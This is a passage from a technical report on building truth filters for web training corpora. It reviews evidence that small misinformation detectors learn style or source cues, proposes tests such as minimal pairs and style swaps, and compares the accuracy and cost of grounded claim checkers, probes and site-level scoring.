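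Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, measured how much models of different sizes recall. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose by about 16 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, going from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters would add about 19 points. On the third of the test's seven levels of obscurity, models with fewer than a billion parameters scored close to zero, while the largest reached 97%. This fits with Yandex's experience that an 8-billion-parameter student found valuable factual pages that a much smaller one rejected.

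Newer models of the same size did not recall significantly more facts. Reasoning in small models has improved quickly, but storing an arbitrary date takes the same capacity in any model. A developer therefore can't assume that next year's small student will store many more facts, although it may be better at detecting contradictions.

A simple classifier can also draw on the facts stored in a larger model. Ravfogel and colleagues took sentences about which languages people speak and made false versions by swapping in another language. A linear classifier on the internal activations of Llama 3 8B told the true sentences from the false with over 95% accuracy. This is close to a test on minimal pairs, and it shows that a student of 8 billion parameters can pass one when it has stored the facts. In a much smaller model they trained from scratch, this ability appeared only after about 7,500 batches,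 long after the model had memorised the facts.

### Where the argument holds

| Kind of falsehood | Which premise fails | What a small student can do |
|---|---|---|
| Popular myth in familiar wording | The labels do cover it | Learn it as a list, at the risk of flagging debunkings |
| Wrong version of a well-known fact | The student may have stored the fact | Catch some, and more with a larger student |
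| Contradiction or wrong sum | No stored fact is necessary | Little, unless it can reason through the page |
| Obscure error on a page with many known errors | Other claims on the page provide evidence | Flag the page without locating the error |
| Obscure error on an otherwise accurate page | None | No better than chance on a minimal pair |

The argument is therefore strongest for isolated errors in obscure facts. A larger student moves some facts from the last row to the second, but it can't store a fact that almost never appears in its training data.

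The final premise, that training leads the student to rely on style proxies, can hold in every row, even if the student could use a stored fact. If most pages labelled "false" have a sensational tone, training can greatly reduce the student's errors through tone alone, and checking facts will improve its score only on the remaining pages.

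## Evidence on what trained misinformation detectors learn

A student can reduce its training error by learning tone alone. The closest evidence on whether real classifiers do this comes from misinformation detectors, which are classifiers trained on news articles, social media posts or claims labelled true or false. Many are about as small as the FineWeb-Edu student.

An ordinary held-out test can't show whether a detector has learned to recognize falsehood or only features that often accompany it. If most false articles in a dataset are sensational, a detector of sensational writing and a detector of falsehood will get similar scores. Researchers have therefore built tests that separate truth from style, publisher or author.

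### Planting a style cue and reversing it

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors on 16 datasets in *Truth over Tricks*. They had Llama 3 8B rewrite each text in contrasting styles, such as formal and informal. They trained the detectors on formal versions of the false texts and informal versions of the true ones, then tested them on the opposite pairing. They also ran the experiment with the styles swapped and averaged the results. A detector that judged content would do about as well as before, while one that had learned to treat formal text as false would get nearly everything wrong.

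| Difference between the versions | DeBERTa | BERT | Mistral, prompted | Llama 3, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original texts) | 80.2% | 78.1% | 53.9% | 58.8% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 19.2% | 9.1% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Formal or informal tone | 6.7% | 8.8% | 54.3% | 56.4% |
| Simple or complex words | 6.4% | 7.0% | 54.3% | 56.9% |
| Young or old author | 74.6% | 73.4% | 54.5% | 53.8% |

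DeBERTa is a successor to BERT. As with the FineWeb-Edu student, the researchers froze both models and trained only a small classifier on top. An accuracy of 6.7% is much stronger evidence of bias than 50% would be, because a detector that is wrong 93% of the time must be classifying almost every text by its tone. Three detectors designed to resist such biases did little better, with accuracies of 7 to 17%.

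The last row is a control. Llama rewrote the texts in the style of a young or an old author, but three people who compared the versions couldn't tell which was which. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only about 6 points, so rewriting does little harm unless it adds a cue the detector can pick up. Training on the sentiment versions also made DeBERTa better at classifying sentiment in two unrelated datasets, although the training labels were only "true" and "false".

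The prompted models may still be influenced by style, even though their scores stayed steady. They weren't trained on the rewritten texts, so they couldn't learn the planted cue. Averaging over both pairings also hides any bias they already had, because a model that tends to label informal writing false scores lower when the true texts are informal and higher when the false ones are.

Wan and colleagues included two datasets of short factual claims, such as "The last time anyone was on the moon was in December 1972". They made the claims from questions with known answers, using Llama to write a wrong answer for each false version. DeBERTa scored 66.0% and 61.5% on the original claims, but between 2% and 5% when the claims had a planted difference in sentiment, tone or vocabulary.

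### From planted cues to ordinary data

The planted cue predicted the label every time, which style in real text never does, so these results show that detectors will use a style cue but not how much they use one in ordinary data.

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that style points to the right label with probability *q* and the evidence in the content does so with probability *r*. If true and false texts are equally common, and the two kinds of evidence are independent for a given label, the best detector gives them these weights:

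*style: ln( q / (1 − q) )*

*content: ln( r / (1 − r) )*

When style and content disagree, the one with the larger weight determines the verdict. A planted style cue has *q* = 1 and infinite weight, so even a detector that knew all the facts would reduce its training error by following style. If style is right only 60% of the time, its weight is 0.41, and content that is right 80% of the time outweighs it at 1.39. On obscure claims, which the student knows least about, content evidence might be right only 55% of the time. Its weight would then be 0.20, and the weak style cue would determine the verdict.

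In most of the 16 datasets, a text's truth naturally correlates only weakly with its style. Wan and colleagues used a classifier to label each text as subjective or neutral. By their published counts, using this label alone to guess whether a text is true would give the right answer 50 to 60% of the time on 13 datasets. On two others, both from the data-sharing site Kaggle, it would be right 77% and 73% of the time, but most subjective texts are true in one and false in the other. A detector could gain more from style than these figures suggest, because it can pick up finer features than subjectivity.

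The researchers also reversed the natural correlation without rewriting any texts, by choosing which ones went into the training and test sets. Compared with training on a random sample of the same size, DeBERTa's accuracy fell on eight datasets, stayed the same on five and rose on three. It fell most on the two datasets of short factual claims, from 97.8% to 14.1% on one and from 46.7% to 0% on the other.

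Style may not explain those two drops. About nine in ten claims count as neutral in style, so pairing each style with one label also gives the training set mostly one label and the test set mostly the other. A detector that had learned only which label was common would misclassify nearly all of the test set. Even the 97.8% is suspect, because DeBERTa scored only 61.5% on claims from the same set when the labels were balanced. The 2 to 5% from the rewriting experiment is better evidence, because that experiment used each claim in both styles and kept the labels balanced.

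The rises are no more reliable, because they came from test sets of 2, 14 and 27 texts. The rise from 50% to 100% was on the set of two posts. Wan and colleagues also reported the best of five runs, which makes small differences harder to interpret. Reversing the correlation with topic lowered DeBERTa's accuracy on 12 of the 16 datasets, though the test sets were again small.

### Rewriting articles in the style of another outlet

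A researcher can measure how much detectors rely on style in ordinary data by rewriting the test articles but not the training set. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite false articles in the style of CNN and true ones in the style of the National Enquirer, an American tabloid. The table gives macro-F1 before and after the rewriting.

| Dataset | Trained DeBERTa | Prompted GPT-3.5 |
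|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact (political news) | 86.3% → 74.6% | 69.6% → 42.1% |
| GossipCop (celebrity news) | 73.8% → 71.0% | 56.3% → 39.6% |
| LUN (satire, hoaxes and propaganda against reliable news) | 83.7% → 53.3% | 80.0% → 59.6% |

DeBERTa loses 3 to 30 points depending on the dataset, so how much a detector relies on style varies too. Wu and colleagues suggest that the loss is largest on LUN because satire, hoaxes and propaganda each have a distinctive style.

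DeBERTa could have had such a small loss on GossipCop by relying on names rather than checking facts, since rewriting an article in CNN's style leaves a name like Brad Pitt's in place. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, trained a simple word-count model on headlines from FakeNewsNet, the collection that contains both GossipCop and PolitiFact. The words that counted most towards "unreliable" included "brad", "pitt", "jenner" and "trump". This model reached 78% accuracy from headlines alone, compared with 81% for a BERT model that was also given the articles.

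The prompted models' scores fell even more than DeBERTa's on two of the three datasets, which seems to contradict the steady scores in *Truth over Tricks*. The likely reason is that Wu and colleagues gave the sober style only to false articles and the sensational style only to true ones. A model that already treats sensational style as a sign of falsehood therefore scores worse on both. The models date from 2023 and newer ones may do better, but a developer should run this test on the teacher as well as the student.

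The size of the loss also depends on the style chosen. DeBERTa scored 67.2% on LUN when GPT-3.5 imitated The Sun, a British tabloid, and 53.3% when it imitated the National Enquirer. A model told to write like a tabloid may also invent details, which would make "false" the correct label for the rewritten article. Wan and colleagues saw Llama add fabricated details when they asked it to turn a sentence into a news story. Evaluators therefore need to check a sample of the rewrites, and they should report results separately for true and false articles.

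Wu and colleagues also built a detector, SheepDog, that resists this kind of rewriting. GPT-3.5 writes a sober and a sensational version of each training article. Training penalises a RoBERTa model whenever its prediction for either version differs from its prediction for the original. The model also learns to predict which faults GPT-3.5 found in each false article, such as a lack of credible sources. On the rewritten LUN articles, SheepDog scored 85.6%, compared with 52.5% for ordinary RoBERTa. Without the GPT-3.5 versions in training, it scored 53.3%, so they account for almost all of the gain.

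SheepDog also did better than ordinary RoBERTa on the original LUN articles, with 93.0% against 82.1%. The articles must therefore contain useful evidence that RoBERTa had underused because it relied on style. That evidence needn't be factual, because hoaxes and propaganda also differ from reliable news in topic, which the rewriting doesn't change.

### Holding out whole websites

A detector can also do well by recognising the publisher. In NELA, a large news collection, every article carries its website's rating from Media Bias/Fact Check. When Zhou and colleagues split the 2018 articles at random, RoBERTa reached 96.9% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. When no website appeared in both the training and test sets, it averaged 80.4% over five splits, with individual results from below 60% to above 90%.

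The researchers then shuffled the ratings among the websites, so a reliable site might be labelled unreliable, and retrained the detector on a random split. It still reached 95.0%. The shuffled ratings contained no information about reliability, so the detector could only have learned to recognise each website and remember its rating. The 96.9% is therefore almost no evidence that it could recognise unreliable news.

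Holding out websites prevents this kind of memorisation, but a detector can still rely on a new site's resemblance to the training sites. RoBERTa did best on new websites that resembled training sites with the same rating. Its accuracy showed no clear decline over the following year's articles, so new events did not cause a similar problem.

A detector that passes this test has learned something that applies to more than one website, but this could still be a genre or a political style. The labels can't show more than that because each one describes a whole website rather than an individual article.

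Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017), in *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, used labels for individual articles. BuzzFeed journalists had fact-checked the output of nine publishers, three mainstream and six hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided), during a week before the 2016 American election. The researchers counted an article as fake if the journalists had rated it mostly false or a mixture of true and false. They trained classifiers on features such as short character sequences, function words and readability. In the experiments on these nine publishers, they tested each classifier on publishers absent from its training data.

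Classifiers based on writing style separated hyperpartisan from mainstream articles with an F1 of 78%. In an ordinary split of 360 articles from another collection, they separated satire from real news with an F1 of 81%. But they couldn't separate fake articles from real ones within the hyperpartisan publishers. The best F1 was 46%, lower than the 56% from calling every article fake, and accuracy was 55%, lower than the 61% from calling every article real.

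A style filter could still look successful when tested on all nine publishers together. The hyperpartisan classifier flagged 89% of hyperpartisan articles and 38% of mainstream ones. About 39% of the hyperpartisan articles with factual content were fake, compared with 1% of the mainstream ones. If the classifier flagged real and fake articles from the same kind of publisher equally often, it would catch 88% of the fake articles, but it would also flag 56% of the real ones, including 89% of the real ones from hyperpartisan publishers.

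The study is old and covers only one week, and a modern student model could use much richer features than its classifiers did. Comparing within one kind of publisher is still valuable because it removes the difference between publishers that made the filter look successful. A developer can go further and compare true and false pages from the same website.

### True and false text by the same author

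Two pages from one website may still have different authors, but one language model can write both the true and the false text, which keeps the author the same. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) gave CNN articles to Grover, a language model for news, and had it answer a question about each. Human annotators discarded the nonsensical answers and labelled the rest true or false, with good agreement (κ = 0.78). The researchers removed the sentence containing the right answer from each article, then trained a detector based on Grover to separate articles with a true answer added from those with a false one.

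The detector reached 71% accuracy. Always choosing the more common label would give 51%, and a classifier that used only answer length reached 56%. Longer answers were more often false because an answer counted as false if any part was wrong. On false answers of up to ten words, the detector's accuracy was only 62%.

So the detector learned a little about truth, or about something correlated with it. It could have used the rest of the article, since an answer that fits the article badly is more likely to be wrong. A person who read the same texts without outside sources did about as well as the detector, with an F1 of 68% against 71%. A second person, who could look things up, reached 84%. With one person in each condition and about 100 examples, the size of the gap is uncertain, but it suggests that the detector mainly lacked evidence.

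In a second experiment, Schuster and colleagues changed the meaning of human-written New York Times articles while leaving the style almost untouched. They deleted one "not" or "no" from each article and added one somewhere else. The detector distinguished the altered articles from the originals with 53% accuracy, which rose to 65% with three deletions and three additions. People did better than the detector on the articles with two changes, with an F1 of 74%, although the researchers had highlighted the negations for them. Some of the labels are doubtful, because the added word changed the meaning in only 60% of the altered articles that people missed.

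A weak detector can't explain these results, because the same kind of detector was 95% accurate at telling whether a language model had added a single sentence to the end of a human-written article. It was much better at recognising whether a person or a model had written a sentence than whether the sentence was true.

This matters for a web corpus because language models write both accurate and inaccurate pages. A student classifier that has learned to recognize how careless people write may be of little use when the same model wrote both the true and the false text.

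### Baselines that don't know the facts

Comparing a detector with a much simpler model can show how much of its score is achievable without knowledge. On Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts, Zhou and colleagues found that a word-count model reached 86.9% accuracy, slightly more than the 86.4% reported for BERT models. A large language model's knowledge could make little difference on a dataset where word counts are this accurate.

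A related test is the claim-only baseline. Fact-checking datasets such as FEVER, whose 185,445 claims come from altered Wikipedia sentences, supply evidence for or against each claim, but this test gives the model only the claim. If the writers of the false claims often added "not", for example, a model could do well by looking for that word.

A high claim-only score is harder to interpret for a student classifier, because the student never receives evidence. The score could come from stored facts or from patterns in how the false claims were written. Comparing the student with a word-count model and a larger language model can help separate these explanations.

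On the short claims from *Truth over Tricks*, for example, DeBERTa scored 66.0% and 61.5%, while Llama 3 and Mistral, which have far more stored knowledge, scored between 50% and 58.5%. DeBERTa had trained on similar claims, so it may well have learned some pattern typical of the model that generated the wrong answers. Part of its lead could also be luck, since each test set had 200 claims and the reported scores are the best of five runs.

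### How far the evidence applies to a distilled student

Most of these detectors learned from fact-checked news and social media posts. None of the five studies trained a detector on a large language model's verdicts about ordinary web pages, so their scores can't predict how well a classifier distilled from such verdicts would perform.

Some differences might help the student. A teacher judges each page separately, so its labels should depend less on the website than NELA's do. A developer can also afford hundreds of thousands of labels, whereas Wan and colleagues used at most 1,000 texts per dataset. With more labels, a student can learn signals that are too weak to detect in a small sample.

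Other differences might make the problem worse. If the teacher rates certain styles or topics as less truthful than they are, its labels will correlate with style and topic more strongly than actual accuracy does. A web corpus also includes recipes, forum posts, product pages and textbooks, which differ in style much more than news articles do. They probably differ in accuracy too, so a student could greatly reduce its error by recognising the type of page.

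Small language models readily learn to predict the label from a text's style or source, and an ordinary held-out test doesn't reveal this. This general pattern is the finding that carries over best to distilled truth classifiers, so a developer should assume that such a classifier relies on style or source until it passes tests designed to catch this.

### Tests for a distilled truth classifier

The most direct test uses minimal pairs made from real pages. An editor changes one fact on an accurate page, and the student gets the pair right if it gives the false version the higher falsity score. Guessing would get half the pairs right. The test needs about 800 pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a student that gets 55% right from one that guesses.

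In half of the pairs, the original page should contain an error that the editor corrects. Otherwise the student could pass by detecting small signs of editing. Results should be reported separately for well-known and obscure facts, since a small student will have stored few of the obscure ones. The changed fact must be in the part of the page that the student receives.

A style test needs four versions of each story: true and sober, true and sensational, false and sober, and false and sensational. Suppose that a student flags these shares of them:

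| | Sober | Sensational |
|---|---|---|
| True | 10% | 60% |
| False | 20% | 70% |

Making a story false raises the student's chance of flagging it by 10 percentage points, while making it sensational raises that chance by 50. If 90% of the false pages in an ordinary test set were sensational, but only 10% of the true ones, the student would catch 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20% = 65% of the false pages and flag 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15% of the true ones. These scores would make the student look like a useful truth filter, even though it responds five times as strongly to style as to truth.

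The full set of tests would be:

| Test | How to build it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs | Change one fact on a page, in both directions | About 50% correct even on well-known facts |
| Style swap | Write true and false stories in both styles | Style changes the score more than truth does |
| Held-out websites | Keep each website entirely in the training set or the test set | The score falls sharply or varies widely between splits |
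| Same website | Compare true and false pages from one website | The student ranks them no better than chance |
| Same author | Have one language model write true and false passages, then check them by hand | The student does no better than a classifier that uses only length |
| Simple baselines | Train models on word counts, length and topic | The student barely beats them |
| Debunkings | Pair pages that spread a myth with pages that correct it | The student flags both at similar rates |
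| Corpus sample | Have fact-checkers judge random flagged and unflagged pages without seeing the scores | Few flagged pages are false, or many unflagged ones are |

The tests need verified labels rather than the teacher's. Running the teacher on the same tests would show where a student's failure comes from. If both models change their verdicts when a text is rewritten in a sensational style, the developer should correct the labels before trying a larger student. If the teacher passes the minimal pairs and the student fails them, better labels alone won't help, because the student lacks the facts.

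## Giving the small model evidence, and other repairs

A small student can't determine whether the Peace of Westphalia dates from 1648 or 1658 unless it has stored the date. But if it receives the page and a reliable encyclopedia entry, it only has to compare the dates. This turns a closed-book judgment into a grounded one, which small models make nearly as well as large ones.

### Comparing a claim with a source

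In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) used distillation to train a student for this kind of task, deciding whether a summary agrees with the news article it summarises. They first trained five summarising models of different sizes and ran them on the same articles. The smaller models made many more mistakes, which gave the researchers a large supply of natural errors. The teacher, Google's FLAN-PaLM with 540 billion parameters, then labelled about 1.4 million summaries as consistent or inconsistent. Experts checked 100 of these labels and found 89% correct.

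The student, a T5 model with 11 billion parameters, scored 87.8% on ROC-AUC, the chance that a model rates a random consistent summary above a random inconsistent one. The teacher scored 84.9%, and the same T5 model without the teacher's labels scored 82.7%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the student outperformed its teacher because it specialised in one task and was trained on the right kind of text. T5-base, a much smaller version, scored 81.9% after training on only 100,000 of the summaries.

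In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) trained a 770-million-parameter checker. They used GPT-4 to write many of the training documents so that a claim followed only from two sentences taken together. One claim is that the Tijuana Stadium holds 3,000 people. According to the supporting document, it used to hold 1,500 and a renovation doubled its capacity. Another version of the document leaves out the renovation and so no longer supports the claim.

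These examples also make style proxies much less useful. The same claim appears with both labels, so the model can't predict the label from the claim's tone or topic and has to use the document.

MiniCheck reached a *balanced accuracy* of 74.7%, against 75.3% for GPT-4. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Guessing gets 50%. Checking the test's roughly 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

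### The best small checkers of 2026

LLM-AggreFact, the test that Tang and colleagues assembled, has since gained an eleventh dataset and become the standard leaderboard for this task. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists its best systems as of November 2026. Hobbs and Hinson also tested an unnamed frontier model on a tenth of the claims. The score for the 7-billion-parameter model comes from *Bespoke MiniCheck*, the documentation published by its developer, Bespoke Labs.

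| Checker | Parameters | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | 77.4% |
| nimble-v4 | 9 billion | 77.8% |
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5% |
| Frontier model, one question per claim | Not published | 79.6% (sample) |

A 9-billion-parameter model is therefore within about two points of a frontier model. Part of the remaining error may come from the test itself, since all the leading systems score about 60% on ExpertQA, one of its eleven datasets.

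*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but writes no text. On 495 claims, GPT-6 Astra had a balanced accuracy of 73.8% and Jev 73.3%. Jev cost $0.048 per 1,000 claims and GPT-6 Astra $8.93, a 187-fold difference. But Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for GPT-6 Astra, and in a truth filter such errors leave false claims in the corpus.

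### Finding a source and trusting it

All of these tests supply the evidence document. A web page comes without one, so a developer has to search for evidence. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) does this for text written by language models. It uses each sentence as a Google query and collects the short extracts from the top ten results. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters then lists every checkable claim in the text and marks each one supported or unsupported in a single pass.

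The training labels came from VeriScore, a slower pipeline that makes about 60 model calls and searches per text. The new model gave 66% of VeriScore's claims the same verdict and 18% a different one, and it missed 15%. Its scores for whole texts correlated at 0.80 with VeriScore's.

A true claim may be labeled "unsupported" because the search missed the right document. This matters when the labels decide whether to discard a page. Two of the commercial checkers that Hobbs and Hinson tested accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. On a page of 40 true claims, such a checker would wrongly flag four or five. A developer could allow for this by discarding only pages with at least nine flags. Suppose again that good pages are 99% accurate and bad ones 59%. If the checker's mistakes are independent and every true claim has a source, this rule removes 96%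 of the bad pages and 4% of the good ones.

Now suppose the search finds no source for 30% of the true claims. The checker marks them as unsupported, and the same rule discards 84% of the good pages. The losses would be worst on obscure subjects, where sources are hardest to find. A corpus filter therefore needs a checker with three verdicts (supported, contradicted and no evidence), and only contradictions should count against a page. MiniCheck combines the last two because contradictions are rare in its test data.

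The source can also be wrong. Tang and colleagues count a claim as supported if any document supports it. That is reasonable when the documents are trustworthy, but on the open web a single copy of a hoax would confirm it. Rajendhran and colleagues found that Google sometimes returned both supporting and contradicting passages for the same claim, which could reverse the verdict. Restricting the search to an encyclopedia and a set of textbooks would reduce this problem but leave many more claims without evidence.

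Grounded checking therefore removes the need to store facts and can remove most of the incentive to judge by style, but the developer still has to decide which sources to believe.

### The cost of checking every claim

The computing time for checking a corpus is

*GPU-hours = pages × claims per page / (3,600 × checks per second)*

Checking the claims in the 23.6 billion pages of *Essential-Web v1.0* would take 131,000 GPU-hours, assuming 20 claims per page and 1,000 checks per second per GPU. Both assumptions look optimistic.

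VeriScore found an average of 16 claims in texts of 298 tokens and 20 in texts of 366, or about 54 per 1,000 tokens. Many of these texts answered prompts chosen to produce facts, so an ordinary web page of 1,000 tokens probably has fewer. Forty claims per page is a reasonable middle value and gives 944 billion checks.

MiniCheck's cost of $0.24 implies about 12 checks per second at the $0.80 an hour that Tang and colleagues assumed for an A6000 graphics processor. A newer processor, the H100, could do about 320 checks per second with a model of MiniCheck's size and 28 with a 9-billion-parameter model, if it sustains 400 trillion operations per second. These estimates are based on roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token and about 800 tokens per check on this test.

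The table also includes a cheaper way to use a large model, from *DEER* (2025), a test of AI-written research reports. DEER's pipeline selects the two most relevant passages from each source and checks 20 claims per call. It costs $0.95 per 1,000 claims and was 77% accurate on ordinary claims.

| Checker | GPU-hours for 944 billion checks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck on an A6000, measured speed | 22 million | $17.5 million |
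| Model of the same size on an H100, estimated | 0.8 million | $2.4 million |
| 9-billion-parameter model on an H100, estimated | 9.4 million | $28 million |
| Jev, at its listed price | – | $45 million |
| Large model in batches, as in *DEER* | – | $900 million |
| GPT-6 Astra, one claim per call | – | $8.4 billion |

The H100 rows assume $3 an hour. Checking with a small model is expensive but within reach of a large developer.

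Extracting the claims adds to the cost. VeriScore's lists of claims were about nine-tenths as long as the original texts, so a model would have to write about 21 trillion tokens to list every claim in the corpus, which would cost about $64 million at Gemini 3 Flash's output price. A developer can avoid most of this cost by checking whole sentences. Tang and colleagues found that splitting sentences into single facts didn't consistently improve accuracy. They found that rewriting sentences to make sense on their own didn't help either, but they still expect it to matter for search, since a query like "it opened in 1962" won't find the right building.

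Search costs far more than either step. At Google's search price, one search per claim would cost about $13 billion. Rajendhran and colleagues cut their search costs by 39% by searching by sentence, but the same saving here would still leave a cost of about $8 billion. A developer would have to build a private search index, and the quality of that index would limit the accuracy of the whole system.

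### Checking repeated claims once

Many pages repeat the same claims, and a stored verdict could serve all of them. If a share *s* of the claims appear only once, and each of the others appears *r* times on average, the share that still needs checking is

*s + (1 − s) / r*

If *s* is 60% and *r* is 20, the developer must still check 62% of the claims. If *s* is 20% and *r* is 50, the figure falls to 22%, and Google searches would cost about $2.8 billion. Both pairs of values are illustrative. The saving can't exceed 1 − *s*, because every claim that appears once needs its own check. A small sample would overestimate *s*, since a claim that appears once in the sample may appear thousands of times in the corpus.

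Recognising repeated claims is also risky. This is usually done by comparing embeddings, but "signed in 1648" and "signed in 1658" have very similar embeddings. If the system treats them as one claim, it gives the false version the true version's verdict. Two claims can therefore share a verdict only if their names, dates and numbers match exactly.

### Training on minimal pairs

The remaining repairs keep a student that receives only the page. One of them is to train it on minimal pairs, so that style no longer predicts the label. For each pair, training can minimise

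*loss = ln(1 + e^(score(true) − score(false)))*

where the score measures falsity. The loss is small when the false version scores well above the true one. For a student like FineWeb-Edu's, with weights *w* on a frozen embedding *e*, the difference between the two scores is

*score(false) − score(true) = w · (e(false) − e(true))*

Features that the two embeddings share, such as a formal tone, cancel out, leaving the effect of the changed fact. That effect may be tiny in a frozen embedding, so the developer should train the whole model.

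The danger is that the student learns to recognise the editing. Gekhman and colleagues compared training data made in different ways for their grounded checker. FactCC, an older method, created errors with rules such as swapping names and numbers. A T5 model trained on its examples scored 81.2% on articles from the news collection used in training but only 65.1% on articles from another. When trained instead on the same number of natural errors made by summarising models, it scored 86.2% and 85.7%. Corrections in the edit histories of web pages could supply natural pairs for a text-only student.

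This repair removes the reward for relying on tone, topic or source, but it doesn't supply missing facts. The student's accuracy on an ordinary test set may fall, because it can no longer use style as a cue.

### Rewriting the text to remove its style

Wan and colleagues found that their detectors followed planted style cues almost perfectly. They also tested a remedy called SMF, in which a large model rewrites every text before the detector receives it, in both training and use. The rewrite can be a paraphrase, a summary that keeps only the factual content, or a version in a neutral style. The table shows DeBERTa's accuracy on test data where the style cue from training is reversed.

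| Planted cue | No repair | Paraphrase | Factual summary | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 19.2% | 22.7% | 45.4% | 44.0% |
| Formal or informal tone | 6.7% | 52.5% | 48.6% | 50.6% |
| Simple or complex words | 6.4% | 56.9% | 33.6% | 41.5% |
| Author's age (control) | 74.6% | 71.9% | 69.5% | 72.2% |

The gains are large, but no variant gets close to DeBERTa's 80.2% on the original texts, and results below 50% suggest that the detector still relies partly on the cue. Paraphrasing hardly helps with sentiment, probably because a faithful paraphrase of an angry text is still angry. Combining two rewrites works better. On a set of posts about vaccines, making the sentiment neutral and then summarising raised accuracy from 45% to 69%. In the control row, where there is no effective cue to remove, rewriting lowers accuracy by 2 to 5 points, perhaps because it sometimes changes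 the facts.

SMF doesn't suit a web corpus, because the large model has to rewrite every page. At Gemini 3 Flash's prices, paraphrasing 23.6 trillion tokens would cost about $83 million, while reading them once would cost $12 million. A developer who can afford the rewriting could have the large model judge the pages directly. Wu and colleagues' detector, SheepDog, uses rewritten articles only in training. Rewriting each page in a sample of 460,000 twice would cost about $3,200. Training on these rewrites makes the student less sensitive to their styles, but it doesn't stop the student from relying on topic cues or give it the facts it lacks.

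### Scores for whole websites

A developer can also grade whole websites, then use each page's address to look up its site's grade. Because there are far fewer websites than pages, the developer can grade them with a strong model and web search. Checking 100 claims on each of a million websites would cost about $2.3 million with GPT-6 Astra and one Google search per claim. For a site where 5% of claims are false, the estimated rate would usually be within about 4 percentage points of the true one.

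This helps more when the errors are concentrated in a few sites. Suppose nine sites in ten are 99% accurate, the rest are 59% accurate, and all have the same number of claims. Discarding the less accurate sites removes 82% of the false claims and 6% of the true ones. If every site were 95% accurate, discarding a tenth of them would remove a tenth of the false claims.

The score should remain a lookup, because a student trained on it can learn to recognise the sites, as Zhou and colleagues' detector did when trained on shuffled ratings. A lookup doesn't depend on the student's knowledge or the page's style. However, it misses isolated errors on good sites and works poorly for forums and blogging platforms, where one address hosts thousands of authors.

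### Scores for clusters of similar pages

Similar pages can also share a label. *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings to arrange a corpus into a tree of clusters of similar pages. Starting with the whole corpus as one cluster, a large model scores up to 100 random pages. If their average score is high enough, the filter keeps the entire cluster, and if it is low enough, the filter discards it. Otherwise, the filter splits the cluster into smaller ones and repeats the process on each.

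The large model had to score fewer than 10% of the text chunks. Language models with up to 4 billion parameters did 1 to 5% better, in relative terms, when trained on the filtered text than on unfiltered text. But the prompts in these experiments asked about educational value and general quality rather than truthfulness. The method also depends on most pages in a cluster deserving the same label.

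Truth may often fail to meet this condition, because a page with the right date for the Peace of Westphalia and a copy with the wrong one will almost certainly land in the same cluster. A low base rate of false pages causes another problem. If 5% of all pages are false and the filter accepts any cluster that is at least 90% true, it will probably accept the whole corpus at the first step. A stricter limit would require far more than 100 pages per cluster, because the filter would have to distinguish small error rates.

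The method could still find groups of pages that are nearly all false, such as advertisements for the same miracle cure. It needs no student, so it avoids the errors that distillation adds. But it keeps the teacher's biases, and it can't separate true and false pages on the same subject.

### Reading a larger model's activations

A developer can also try to use the facts stored in a larger model without asking it for an answer, by training a small classifier, or *probe*, on its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Ravfogel and colleagues did this successfully with Llama 3 8B.

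Much of the other work on such signals concerns a model's own answers. In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) gave factual questions to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and recorded the activity of individual neurons just before each answer began. A probe used this activity to predict whether the answer would be wrong. For the Mistral model, the probe gave a wrong answer a higher risk score than a right one 82.5% of the time. Large random sets of neurons worked about as well as selected ones, so the signal appears to be spread widely through the model.

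This signal may not carry over to text written by other people. The activations before an answer may show whether the model can recall a fact, but a filter has to determine whether a given statement matches that fact. A model that has learned when the Peace of Westphalia was signed could produce the same signal for a page with the correct year, 1648, and a page with 1658. The signal would still help identify claims that the model can't judge, which could then be checked with a search.

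Derogar Odolou and colleagues trained a new probe even when they moved from one set of questions to another, and reused only the choice of neurons. A developer should therefore train the probe on statements from real pages and test it on minimal pairs from websites that are not in the training data.

Using the same estimate of two operations per parameter per token, an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 260,000 H100-hours to read all 23.6 trillion tokens, at a moderate cost of $0.8 million. One pass gives activations for every sentence, so the probe could also identify the suspicious claim. This repair gives the filter more stored facts, but it will still lack obscure ones, and it may score popular myths as true if the model has learned them. The probe could also still learn style instead of truth, so the training examples still need to separate the two.

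### Using the repairs together

These methods are more affordable in a cascade. Website scores and a probe could select 5% of the pages, about 1.2 billion, and a grounded checker could examine the five most doubtful claims on each. Those 5.9 billion checks would cost about $0.3 million at Jev's price. Google searches for them would cost another $83 million, so even this version would benefit from a private index.

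Sending uncertain cases to a frontier model may help less than expected. When Do Rosario and Atef sent the claims on which Jev was least confident to GPT-6 Astra, the results were no better than when they sent the same share of claims at random. With only 495 claims, however, the test could have missed a modest benefit.

A false page would probably never reach the grounded checker if it were written in a sober style, appeared on a good website, and covered a subject the model has learned little about. The developer should therefore also send the checker a random sample of the unselected pages, to estimate how many false pages the first stage misses.

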